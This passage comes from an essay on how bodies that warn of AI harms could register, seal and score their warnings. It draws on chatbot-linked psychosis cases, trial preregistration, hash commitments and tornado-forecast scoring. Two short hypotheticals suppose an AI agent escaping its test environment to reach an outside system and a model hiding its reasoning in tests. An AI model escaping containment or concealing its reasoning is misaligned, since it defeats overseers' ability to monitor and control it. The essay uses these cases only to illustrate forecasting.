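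Later cases show that the invented rule still has gaps. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man whose chatbot presented his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening, but drugs were involved too. The rule leaves unclear whether such a case counts. In August 2026 Danish psychiatrists described a man in his twenties who came to believe, over weeks of intense ChatGPT use, that he could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. He contacted several politicians, much like the invented patient who wrote to Al Gore. Yet neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, so he falls outside the definition. If his illness were taken as proof that he was prone to psychosis all along, the warning would cover everyone who ever became psychotic.

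Østergaard also co-wrote that report, and his research group produced the largest study of the question so far. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the group screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 for whom chatbots had potentially harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. It was proper for Østergaard to investigate his own hypothesis, and few others were looking. But someone whose reputation depends on a warning shouldn't also decide whether it came true, so the registered version names outside adjudicators.

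None of this evidence shows that chatbots make psychosis more common. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If one person in 5,000 develops psychosis each year, about 160,000 of those users would become ill within a year even if chatbots were harmless, and many would talk to the chatbot about their delusions. Østergaard said in 2025 that he was "quite certain" of a causal link but that his opinion was uninteresting until somebody tested it. He called for case reports, interviews with patients and controlled experiments. Research has been slow. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* included seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on invented users.

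It would have been better to write two entries, one predicting documented cases and the other predicting that heavy users would develop psychosis more often than similar people who don't use chatbots. The first would be a hit, though an easy one because chatbots have so many users, and the second would still be open. Scoring a broader claim, that chatbots are bad for psychiatric patients overall, would also mean weighing the benefits. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that 32 patients in the Danish records had used chatbots in apparently helpful ways, such as learning about their symptoms or relieving loneliness.

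His 2025 editorial adds a warning that chatbots may also trigger or worsen mania. It proposes four mechanisms, including reinforcement of an elated mood and loss of sleep, but again gives no deadline, threshold or probability.

### What medicine and psychology learned from registration

Medical researchers have dealt for decades with the problem of predictions that can be changed after the results are known. A trial of a new drug may measure twenty outcomes, such as blood pressure after six weeks or deaths after a year. If the drug does nothing, each outcome still has a 5% chance of passing the usual test of statistical significance. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers who can choose their main outcome afterwards can therefore often report a success even when the drug does nothing.

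Trial registers exist to prevent this. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Researchers must state which treatments they will compare, whom they will enrol, what they will measure, and when they will measure each main outcome. Since 2005, leading medical journals have made it a condition of publication that a trial be registered before its first patient enrols.

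Registration alone didn't stop researchers from switching outcomes. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the plans registered beforehand. Only nine needed no correction. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five outcomes without saying they were new. The team sent a correction letter about each of the other 58 trials. The journals published 23 of these letters, after a median delay of 99 days.

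The switches weren't necessarily dishonest, and some may have had good reasons that the papers left out. But these were prominent journals, and their reviewers could have compared each paper with its public plan in an afternoon. An evaluation body's register would probably go unchecked too, unless someone had the job of comparing the body's claims after an incident with what it wrote before.

Psychologists adopted preregistration later, after discovering how many of their findings were unreliable. When one large project repeated 100 published experiments, only 36% of the repetitions produced statistically significant results, compared with 97% of the originals. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, and sees this as early evidence that the reform works. It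 may be, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

Plans sometimes have to change, so a register needs a rule for changes. Goldacre's team objected to changes only when researchers didn't declare them in their papers. Vaccaro would let researchers plan in stages if they fix the conditions in advance. For example, they could commit to using harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right in a pilot.

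Warnings need a stricter rule than experiments because it is very easy to find a reasonable explanation for a change once the outcome is known. Until then, a body should be free to amend a warning if it gives the date and the reason, but the old text should stay in the register and count towards the score. If a body gives an incident a 20% chance in January and raises this to 60% in June, it should be judged on 20% for the first five months and on 60% after that. If it lowers the threshold from $1 million to $100,000, it has issued a second warning, and the first still counts. After the outcome is known, the body can correct only mistakes that don't affect the verdict, such as spelling mistakes.

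### Proposals for AI evaluation

Experiments on AI models are even easier to adjust than drug trials, because each attempt takes so few resources. Vaccaro demonstrated this by testing whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She used 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse, so a researcher who reported only one combination could have reached any of these conclusions.

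Vaccaro's template asks researchers to register the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome and the rule for interpreting it. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. She concedes that dishonest researchers could lie about this, but they would leave a record that others could check. Some economists argue that preregistration is pointless when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. She replies that cheap experiments need it more, because the expense of human studies used to discourage people from trying everything.

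*PREP-Eval*, a public manuscript that Carro, Burnell and colleagues have submitted to the Association for Computing Machinery, is the most detailed proposal for testing AI systems. It divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and review. At the end of the planning phase, the evaluators deposit their plan in a repository that records the date. At the end of the review phase, they add a final report that explains every departure from the plan. If the plan is sensitive, they can keep it private or share it only with a review board.

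Carro and colleagues want to make selective reporting visible. They complain that leading developers publish test results for new models with little explanation of why they chose those tests or whether they ran others. They applied the protocol to six examples, but five were existing studies, so nobody can tell from those five whether the protocol would have improved the results. They also say it suits neither urgent nor purely exploratory work, which may rule it out for many safety tests in the last days before a release.

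Interest in preregistration is growing, though few people are required to do it. Carro and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute already preregisters evaluations. According to a post on Manifund, a fundraising site, a January draft from NIST, the American standards agency, likens setting criteria in advance to preregistration. But Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, point out that AI conferences and journals don't require preregistration. Two workshops on the practice, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020 and 2021, attracted few papers.

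All these proposals concern tests, and even a preregistered test result isn't a warning by itself. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting evaluations, comes closest to providing one, because evaluators using it record, before running a test, how well they expect the system to perform. A body could go further and register a sentence such as "If the model solves more than half of these tasks, we will put the chance of a real break-in within a year at 30%." The test result would then lead directly to a warning, and the body couldn't revise afterwards how alarming the score was.

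### Failures nobody can describe yet

Some of the most worrying failures may be of kinds nobody has seen. The term "AI psychosis" did not exist in 2023, so a rule that required the term would have missed every case.

A body can warn of a failure without knowing its cause by describing the consequences. For example, it might warn that a developer will withdraw a model within 90 days of release because of behaviour that the model's pre-release report did not mention. An adjudicator can check this without knowing in advance what the behaviour will be. However, the body would also get credit for a withdrawal it would never have imagined, so scorers should treat such a warning as a forecast of how often surprises happen, not as insight into any particular one.

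Authors can also give examples, as Østergaard did with his invented patients. An adjudicator can tell what the author had in mind better from examples than from a definition. But if an author gives enough examples, one will eventually come true, so the register should have a rule on whether the adjudicator must find a close match or only something of the same general kind.

A body can also register a vague concern now and commit to making it specific later. For example, it might promise to publish a full warning within 30 days if a specified sign appears, such as a model hiding its reasoning in two separate tests. Adjudicators can then at least check whether it kept the promise.

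### Unlikely disasters

Warnings of unlikely disasters are easy to write precisely but very hard to check. Suppose an organisation gives each of ten unrelated disasters a 1% chance of happening this year, and a sceptic gives each 0.1%. The chance that none of them happens is 90% if the organisation is right and 99% if the sceptic is right, so a year with no disasters is almost no evidence for either side. The organisation would have to issue about 300 such warnings before a record with no disasters counted heavily against it, since at 1% each there would be a 95% chance of at least one.

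These warnings may still be the most important ones in the register. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths averages out to 100 deaths, and a government might reasonably spend a lot to avoid that. The body should state the probability and the size of the harm separately, so that nobody mistakes a grave warning for a confident one. Carro and colleagues make a similar point about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They think it should aim to estimate risk from the probability and impact of problems, rather than to find as many as possible.

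The body can also break the disaster into steps. It might estimate a 20% chance that an agent escapes its test environment within a year, a 25% chance that an escaped agent reaches a vital outside system, and a 20% chance that it then does great damage. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of disaster by this route. The first step is common enough to score within a few years, and the second perhaps within ten. A good record on these two steps gives some reason to trust the estimate for the third, but it doesn't test that estimate directly, and the disaster may come by a route the body left out.

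### Room for hunches

These requirements could discourage people from issuing warnings. Østergaard wrote in 2025 that his original concern had been "merely based on speculation". If a journal had demanded a probability, a threshold and two outside adjudicators, he might not have published it, and psychiatrists would have lost a useful early idea. Vaccaro discusses a similar objection, that compulsory preregistration would prevent the accidental discoveries through which researchers often find odd behaviour in AI models. She answers that researchers can still explore freely if they label the results as exploratory.

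A register can do the same by keeping a separate class of entries for hunches. These would need only a date, an author and a description of the worry, and they would not be scored, whether or not they came true. The author could turn a hunch into a full warning at any time before the outcome was known, and the lead time would run from the date of the full warning.

Hunches can be useful without a score because they help people know what to look for. When the young Danish man arrived at a psychiatric emergency department in 2025, he mentioned that some of his ideas had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. The staff didn't ask him any more about it, and the chatbot's part in his illness became known only months later, after he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist. If the staff had known about a register that included such a hunch, they might have asked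 him more.

A body could file all its warnings as hunches and then, after an incident, show journalists the one that matched it. The register can't prevent this entirely, but it can publish the number of hunches next to the number of scored warnings and mark each hunch "unscored" wherever it appears.

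## How can a body prove when it gave a warning, and that it hid no others?

The easiest way to prove the date of a warning is to publish it where strangers will copy it. In May 2026 Anthropic launched a public dashboard of software flaws found by its AI models. The next day, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted its figures on a public mailing list, including 1,596 flaws reported to 281 open-source projects. Anthropic has since updated the dashboard, but it can't alter the list's archive, so anyone can still check the May figures there.

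A date on a body's own website is weaker evidence because the body can change it, sometimes for innocent reasons. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some dates moved a day later when the company switched from Pacific Time to UTC. The company also replaced one type of date with another that can be earlier. Anthropic disclosed both changes, but a body that wanted an extra month of lead time could change a date without disclosing it.

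Third-party registers prevent a body from backdating, changing or deleting a warning it has filed. The best known is OSF, a website where researchers preregister studies. In a 2015 notice to users, quoted in Fitneva (2015), OSF described registrations as frozen, time-stamped snapshots that cannot be deleted. An entry is good evidence that its text existed in that form by the date shown, but it doesn't show what else its author wrote or where.

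Authors can also keep a registration secret until a date they choose, up to four years away, when the text becomes public, according to a guide from EGAP (2021). Until then, visitors get a "Page Not Found" error, as *Leveraging View-Only Links for Private Projects and Embargoed Preregistrations on OSF* explains, so they can't see that the registration exists.

A register also has to outlast the warnings in it. OSF is closing its project workspaces because it doesn't expect to raise the $4 million to $5 million a year they would require, according to the Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing*. Preregistration will continue and existing public projects will stay online, but a body that issues warnings about the 2030s should probably deposit them in two places.

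### Sealing a warning

Some warnings can't be published yet because they would help an attacker or reveal something a developer shared in confidence. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government but were not publishing their methods or "exact discovery timelines". Withholding these details may well be prudent, but it prevents outsiders from checking how long the companies had known.

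A cryptographic commitment lets a body prove later what it wrote without revealing the text now. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. The function SHA-256 always produces 64 characters, and for the text "abc" they begin with ba7816bf. Changing one comma in a file completely changes its hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to make two files with the same hash. Valsorda (2026), in *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers*, still considers SHA-256 sound.

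To seal a warning, a body takes four steps.

1. It writes the full text, including its own name, and saves the file.
2. It adds a long random string generated by a computer.
3. It calculates the SHA-256 hash of the whole file and publishes the hash.
4. When secrecy is no longer necessary, it publishes the file, including the random string. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

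The random string prevents people from guessing the text. Suppose a body's warnings all follow a standard form that gives a company, a type of harm, a deadline and a probability. With 20 companies, 50 harms, 60 deadlines and 101 whole-number percentages, there are about 6 million possible warnings. Without the string, a laptop could hash them all in seconds and find the match. Valsorda recommends 32 random bytes for random identifiers, and the same length works well here, because an attacker would have to try about 10⁷⁷ strings for each possible warning. But the body must not lose the string, because nobody can check the seal without it.

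Scientists once used anagrams in much the same way. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*, and two years later he revealed that they stood for *ut tensio, sic vis*, his law that a spring's force is proportional to its extension. In 1610 Galileo announced in a Latin anagram that Saturn appeared to be three bodies, but Johannes Kepler unscrambled it into a message about two moons of Mars. Because the same letters can form several sentences, an author could choose among them after learning the facts, which a modern hash function prevents.

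In April 2026, Anthropic's security researchers published 15 hashes of reports and attack programs for software flaws that they could not yet describe safely (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). They promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. They noted that the hashes prove nothing about what the files contain and that the files "could be empty", so until a body releases a file, outsiders know only that the file existed.

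Anthropic now keeps a ledger of such hashes on its dashboard. Its list of what goes into each sealed file doesn't include a random string. The omission probably matters little for these files, since few people could guess a detailed technical description word for word, but it would matter much more for a one-sentence warning.

### Getting the date from someone else

A hash also needs a date that the body can't choose. One source is a trusted timestamp, which follows the internet standard RFC 3161. KGS Software's *Time Stamp Service* describes how an archive sends a document's hash to a timestamping authority, which returns a digitally signed record of the hash and the time. The authority never sees the text. The archive stores the record with the document, and an auditor later recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the authority's signature.

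The auditor also has to trust the timestamping authority. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) allows an organisation to run its own timestamping service for internal purposes, but outsiders have little reason to believe an evaluation body that certifies its own dates. Using two unconnected authorities would make cheating harder.

Timestamps also depend on signatures that nobody can forge. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive government systems to replace older cryptography more quickly. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many digital signatures use, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified other methods. If Valsorda is right, anyone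 able to carry out the attack could forge an authority's signature and backdate a new document. Owners of timestamps that use these curves can protect them by having an authority stamp the document and its old timestamp together with a newer kind of signature before forgery becomes practical.

A public log makes it harder to backdate or delete warnings because many people can hold evidence of what it contained. The usual design is a hash tree. If the log has eight entries, the operator hashes each one, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. Repeating this leaves two and then one, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator stores the entries and the tree, and regularly publishes a signed, dated root.

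To check that a particular warning is in the log, an auditor recalculates the root from the warning and the hashes beside its path to the root, which the operator supplies. This takes three hashes in a log of eight entries and at most 13 in a log of 7,349. To check that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date, the auditor uses a few more hashes to confirm that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. An operator could still show different logs to different people, so auditors also have to compare the roots they receive.

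Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. The company promises never to remove a hash, and marks withdrawn findings instead of deleting them. Anyone with an old copy can check whether it has kept this promise. But Anthropic (2026) says the "date committed" comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it calculated the hash or first listed it. For an outsider, the oldest independent copy containing an entry is better evidence of when that entry existed.

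### Ten sealed predictions

A hash and a timestamp don't stop a body from sealing many predictions and opening only the best. Suppose ten companies are testing new AI agents. On 1 January a body seals ten predictions about where the first serious breach will happen, each naming a different company. In June the seventh company has the breach. The body opens the seventh prediction and says nothing about the others. The hash matches and the timestamp is genuine. Readers think the body picked the right company out of ten, but its predictions covered all ten. Many forecasters who each seal one prediction can create the same false impression without anyone cheating.

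One remedy is to number the entries consecutively. If the opened prediction begins "Entry 7 of 2026", readers know that at least six others exist and can ask to see them. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, numbers the reports in its public list, but the numbers jump by thousands, so readers couldn't tell from them if one was missing. Even with consecutive numbers, readers still can't tell what the other entries predicted, or whether there were more after the seventh.

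A published running total shows how many entries there are, but somebody has to check it. After Anthropic updated its ledger in August 2026, Garrity (2026), who works for the vulnerability data vendor VulnCheck, found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard reported 421 fixed flaws while the ledger showed only 202. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many reported findings were duplicates. Nothing indicates that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but an evaluation body could make similar mistakes, and a false total would hide the predictions that the count should expose. A body can also pad a correct total with trivial warnings.

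The strongest remedy is to require the body to open every entry when it expires, including the wrong ones. In the example, this would expose the trick by the end of the year. Google Project Zero uses such a deadline for its own reports, making each one public after 90 days, or 30 days after a fix if the fix comes before the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019). Since July 2025 the team has also announced each report within about a week, without technical details. For example, its *Reporting Transparency* page lists a report sent to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Anyone can check after the deadline whether the team published it.

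Bodies may miss such deadlines. In June 2026, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) counted ten sealed findings that were still secret after the company's 90-day limit. Anthropic's policy allows extensions and lets the company adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances, so these delays may not have broken its rules. A register of warnings could discourage delay by scoring each unopened entry as a 100% forecast that did not come true, which gives it the worst possible Brier score of 1.

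Opening an entry on time may be unsafe if the flaw is still dangerous when the warning expires, or a contract may let the developer block publication. In either case, the body could show the text to an outside adjudicator, who would confirm that it matched the hash and publish only the verdict. The public would have to trust the adjudicator, but the body couldn't hide its failures.

Finally, each body should have only one log. Otherwise, it could keep ten logs with one prediction in each and show people only the one that did well. It should announce the log's location in advance and accept that it will get no credit for warnings outside the log. Staff could still seal predictions under their own names, or a friendly organisation could do it for them, and these wouldn't appear in the body's log. Nobody can prove that a body has hidden no other warnings, because a search can't cover every laptop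 and notebook. But if only entries in the log count, the body gets no credit for a correct warning it kept elsewhere. Hidden failures can still mislead readers if the body seals only the predictions it feels sure of.

### Was anyone told?

A timestamp proves that a text existed by a certain date. It does not prove who wrote the text, since anyone can timestamp a copy of someone else's work, or that the author believed it, or that anyone was told. A body that seals an accurate warning and shows it to no one may have shown foresight, but it gave nobody a chance to prevent the harm.

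A body that seals a warning should usually also send the text privately to whoever can act on it. It can ask the recipient for a signed receipt that includes the hash and the date, and put the receipt in its log. Some recipients will refuse, because the receipt could later show that they knew about the danger and did nothing. The body can then record only its own claim that it sent the warning.

A body can also tell the public that a warning exists without saying what is in it, as Project Zero does. Willis (2025) argued that this wouldn't help attackers, partly because people already expect complicated software to have flaws. That argument may be weaker for a warning about a new AI model, because attackers could learn where to look from a few words. Partial disclosure can reveal more than intended or confuse people. Valsorda inferred which cryptography was in danger mostly from a list of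 methods that the National Security Agency wanted operators to look for, and Hurst drew a different conclusion from the same list.

Warnings given only by word of mouth are the hardest to check. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that same week that "we were briefed on something" and called it a big deal. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that he later walked this back and told people to follow the agency's guidelines. His first post is dated and is evidence that a briefing took place, but it doesn't show what anyone said there. The people in the room may not remember it accurately, since Fischhoff and Beyth's students misremembered even probabilities they had written down themselves.

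A body that has to warn someone by phone can write a summary the same day, seal it in its log, and send a copy to the person it called. This also makes it harder for the body to give ten officials ten different warnings and later mention only one. A register shouldn't score a warning that nobody wrote down at the time, even though it may have been real and useful.

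## How should a set of warnings be scored?

Meteorologists learned how misleading a simple score can be from tornado forecasts issued in the spring of 1884 by John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps. Twice a day, Finley forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) combines the results in one table.

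| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time without studying the weather. Yet Finley's forecasts were clearly informative, since tornadoes followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and fewer than 1% of his other forecasts. The share of correct forecasts doesn't reflect this because quiet cases outnumbered tornadoes by 54 to 1, so almost all of his correct forecasts were for quiet cases.

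### Scores that expose the problem

Gilbert's remedy was to ignore the correct silences and subtract the hits that a forecaster would get by luck. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 cases would expect 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits. Gilbert's score is

(hits − lucky hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − lucky hits)

which for Finley is (28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8), or 0.216.

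The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested another score the same year. He imagined a forecaster who consults an infallible source some fraction *i* of the time and otherwise guesses at random, and he used *i* as the measure of success. If a fraction *q* of the guesses are "tornado", the forecaster warns before a tornado with frequency *i* + (1 − *i*)*q* and before a quiet period with frequency (1 − *i*)*q*. The difference is *i*, so Peirce's score is the hit rate minus the share of quiet periods for which the forecaster gave a warning. For Finley it is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523.

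| | Finley | Never warning | Always warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 96.6% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Hit rate | 55% | 0% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 28% | none | 1.8% |
| Gilbert's score | 0.216 | 0 | 0 |
| Peirce's score | 0.523 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores give zero to a forecaster who always makes the same forecast, but Gilbert's penalizes false alarms more heavily. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, Gilbert's score would have dropped from 0.216 to 0.130, and Peirce's only from 0.523 to 0.497. Peirce's score subtracts the share of quiet cases that drew a false alarm, and when events are rare, there are so many quiet cases that extra false alarms barely raise that share. An AI evaluation body scored by Peirce's method would therefore have little reason to limit its warnings.

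Gilbert's score also suits AI, where nobody can agree on how many quiet cases there were, because there is a limit to how far extra quiet cases can raise it. If Finley had divided the country into thousands of tiny districts, he would have had far more quiet cases, but with the same hits, misses and false alarms his Gilbert score could never have risen above 28/123, or 0.228. That ratio makes no adjustment for luck, so it needs no count of quiet cases. Gilbert proposed it too, but warned that it depends on how common the event is, so it can't fairly compare a body that predicts frequent small failures with one that predicts rare large ones.

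Some measures are easy to misread. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* calculates an odds ratio of about 45, which means the odds of a tornado were about 45 times higher after a forecast of a tornado than after a forecast of no tornado. It mistakenly explains the ratio as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit. The actual odds of a hit were well below even, because 72 of the 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.

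Finley's table also depends on which tornadoes people saw and reported. He counted a forecast as correct if someone saw a funnel-shaped cloud in the district, and he admitted that his more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the territory. Some of the 72 forecasts counted as false alarms may have been followed by tornadoes that nobody reported.

### Scoring probabilities

Finley's forecasts were all or nothing. Suppose instead that three evaluation bodies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each give probabilities for the same 20 warnings, and 5 of the 20 come true. Ash gives every warning 25%. Birch gives every warning 90%. Cedar gives 60% to 5 warnings, 3 of which come true, and 10% to the other 15, 2 of which come true.

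To calculate Ash's Brier score, add (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 for each of the 5 events and (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 for each of the 15 non-events. The total is 3.75, and dividing by 20 gives 0.1875. For Birch, each event adds 0.01 and each non-event adds 0.81, so the total is 12.2 and the score is 0.61.

A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. The usual comparison is with a forecaster who knows only the base rate and gives it to every case:

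skill score = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the base rate)

A perfect forecaster gets 1, and anyone who does no better than the base rate gets 0.

| | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Ash: 25% for all | 0.1875 | 0 |
| Birch: 90% for all | 0.61 | −2.25 |
| Cedar: 60% for five, 10% for fifteen | 0.1475 | 0.21 |

Ash is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one case from another, like the body in the first section that gave every system a 16% chance. Its skill score is 0 because its forecasts all equal the base rate. Cedar is less well calibrated, but an official who followed up its five most worrying warnings would have found three of the five real problems.

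The result depends on which cases the scorers include. Suppose Ash had picked its 20 warnings from 500 AI systems, giving the other 480 a 1% chance of trouble, and 5 of those 480 also had problems. The base rate would then be 10 in 500, or 2%, and Ash's skill score over all 500 would be 0.11. Ash couldn't tell which of the 20 systems it warned about would have problems, but it did pick out a group that was much more likely to have them than the rest. Scorers who look only at the warnings will miss this skill, which may matter most to a regulator with hundreds of systems to watch.

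The base rate can come from the past or from the cases being scored. If only 10% of such warnings had come true in earlier years, a forecaster who used that rate would have scored 0.21 on the 20 warnings, and Ash's skill score would rise from 0 to 0.11. Ash would then get credit for seeing that this year was riskier than usual. The historical rate seems fairer, because nobody could have known the final rate in advance. But it has to be fixed beforehand, and there may be little history to base it on.

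Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe, a property that statisticians call "proper". Suppose Ash's staff correctly believe that a breach has a 25% chance. If they say 25%, their expected score is 0.1875. If they say 90% to get attention, it is 0.61, and if they say 0% to avoid embarrassment, it is 0.25. A prize for the single best score would weaken the incentive to be accurate, though, because a mediocre forecaster might win by exaggerating and getting lucky.

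The Brier score penalizes underestimates of very rare disasters too lightly. If a catastrophe happens, a body that gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980 and a body that gave it 0.1% scores 0.998, although the second thought it ten times less likely. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, separates them better, at 4.6 and 6.9. But it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% and was wrong, so one such forecast can ruin a record. A register could publish both scores.

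### Early warnings and permanent alarm

A longer lead time is usually more useful, but rewarding it directly would favour people who are always alarmed. Suppose a group warns every January that a certain developer will lose control of an agent, and this happens six and a half years after the first warning. If warnings never expire, the group can claim a lead time of six and a half years. If each warning expires after a year, the group has six false alarms, then a hit with a lead time of about six months.

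A body that was worried for good reasons all along could have given the event a 15% chance each year, which would be about right for something that happens once in seven years. Expiry dates penalize such forecasts much less than they penalize predicting the event with certainty every year.

The expiry date should depend on how quickly the danger could develop and how long people need to respond. A warning one day ahead is nearly useless to a developer that needs two weeks to change its plans, so scorers could report the share of incidents that the body warned of at least 14, 30 and 90 days ahead. They should set the same windows for everyone beforehand.

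When warnings are given as probabilities, scorers can credit lead time by averaging the Brier score over the whole time a question is open. Suppose Ash and Cedar are both asked in January whether a new model will cause a breach by the end of the year, and both start at 10%. Cedar goes up to 80% at the start of May, and Ash does the same at the start of November. Because Cedar spends six more months at 80%, Cedar's average score is better than Ash's if the breach happens at the end of December (0.30 against 0.68) and worse if there is no breach (0.43 against 0.12).

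Birch puts the chance of a breach at 80% in January and keeps it there, which gives it an excellent score of 0.04 if the breach happens. But if only one model in ten has a breach and Birch forecasts 80% for all of them, its average score is 0.58. A body that forecast 10% for every model all year would average 0.09.

### Three numbers for tornadoes

The US National Weather Service reports the hit rate, false alarm ratio (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado) and lead time of its tornado warnings. The table lists its goals, as given in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), beside results for 2020 from *How to improve tornado warnings at the National Weather Service* and preliminary results for early June 2024 from the National Weather Service's *Severe Weather Stats for 2024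 (thus far)* (2024).

| | Goal | 2020 | 1–10 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | at least 72% | 61.2% | 53% |
| False alarm ratio | at most 71% | 70% | 80% |
| Lead time | at least 13 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 8.4 minutes |

The June figures come from only 90 warnings. For comparison, forecasters issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to *From Vision to Value*, a presentation by the service's director (Graham, 2026). If the false alarm ratio was the same as in 2020, about 2,100 of these were false alarms.

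The service met its false-alarm goal in 9 of the 12 years after 2010 but has missed its other two goals since 2011, so anyone who looked only at false alarms would think it had improved. Bewley and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. The pattern fits the explanation in the research literature that forecasters became more reluctant to issue warnings after the spring of 2011, when a tornado struck Joplin, Missouri. Fewer warnings meant fewer false alarms, but also more tornadoes without a warning and less time to take shelter. In *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, Gerard (2026), a former government meteorologist, argues that the service stopped treating these warnings as its top priority and that the problems began well before the recent staff cuts.

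The official lead time also combines whether a warning came in advance with how far in advance it came, and an AI register should keep these separate. The National Weather Service divides each tornado into one-minute segments, gives each segment without a warning a lead time of zero, and averages all the segments. In December 2022, a tornado near Dallas was on the ground for 16 minutes and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down, but the official method gave the warning a positive lead time of 2.65 minutes. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) uses two clearer figures, the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance and the average lead time for those tornadoes alone.

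Each level of severity also needs separate figures. Bewley and colleagues found that the results for weaker tornadoes, which make up 97% of the total, had hidden the fact that since 2008 the service had met its lead-time goal for the most destructive ones. An AI register that combined minor and serious incidents could hide a success or a failure in the same way.

Vague alerts make any of these scores harder to interpret. Canadian forecasters can attach a tornado tag to a severe thunderstorm warning, and Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* reports that they did this 1,660 times in 2022, on 43% of those warnings. Counting every tag as a tornado warning would produce many false alarms, but ignoring the tags would let forecasters mention tornadoes without risk to their record. Attaching a probability to each tag would solve this problem.

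### When a false alarm is worth its cost

A tornado warning can be worthwhile even if 70% of such warnings are false alarms, because half an hour in the basement is a minor inconvenience compared with being killed. More generally, if acting on a warning costs C and would avoid a loss of L, acting makes sense when the probability p that the warning is correct is greater than C/L, because the expected saving, p × L, is then greater than C.

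The body described in the first section followed 50 AI systems and warned about 10, of which 6 had breaches. Of the 40 it didn't warn about, 2 had breaches. Suppose extra testing costs $2 million per system and would prevent a breach costing $20 million. Testing is then worth its cost if the probability of a breach is above a threshold of 2/20, or 10%. A warning raises that probability to 60%, well above the threshold, and the absence of a warning lowers it to 5%, which is below the threshold.

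| Policy | Cost of testing | Losses avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Test all 50 systems | $100 million | $160 million | $60 million |
| Test the 10 with warnings | $20 million | $120 million | $100 million |

The four false alarms wasted $8 million, but acting on the warnings was still worth $40 million more than the next best policy. At these prices, the developers would lose money by acting on warnings only if false alarms outnumbered hits by more than nine to one.

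Warnings are worth paying for only if they change what somebody does. If testing a system cost $500,000, the threshold probability of a problem above which testing is worthwhile would be 2.5%, and it would make sense to test every system, even those with no warning. If testing cost $15 million, the threshold would be 75%, and even a warning would not justify it. Since readers have different thresholds, a body that issues warnings should publish its probabilities and let readers decide when to act.

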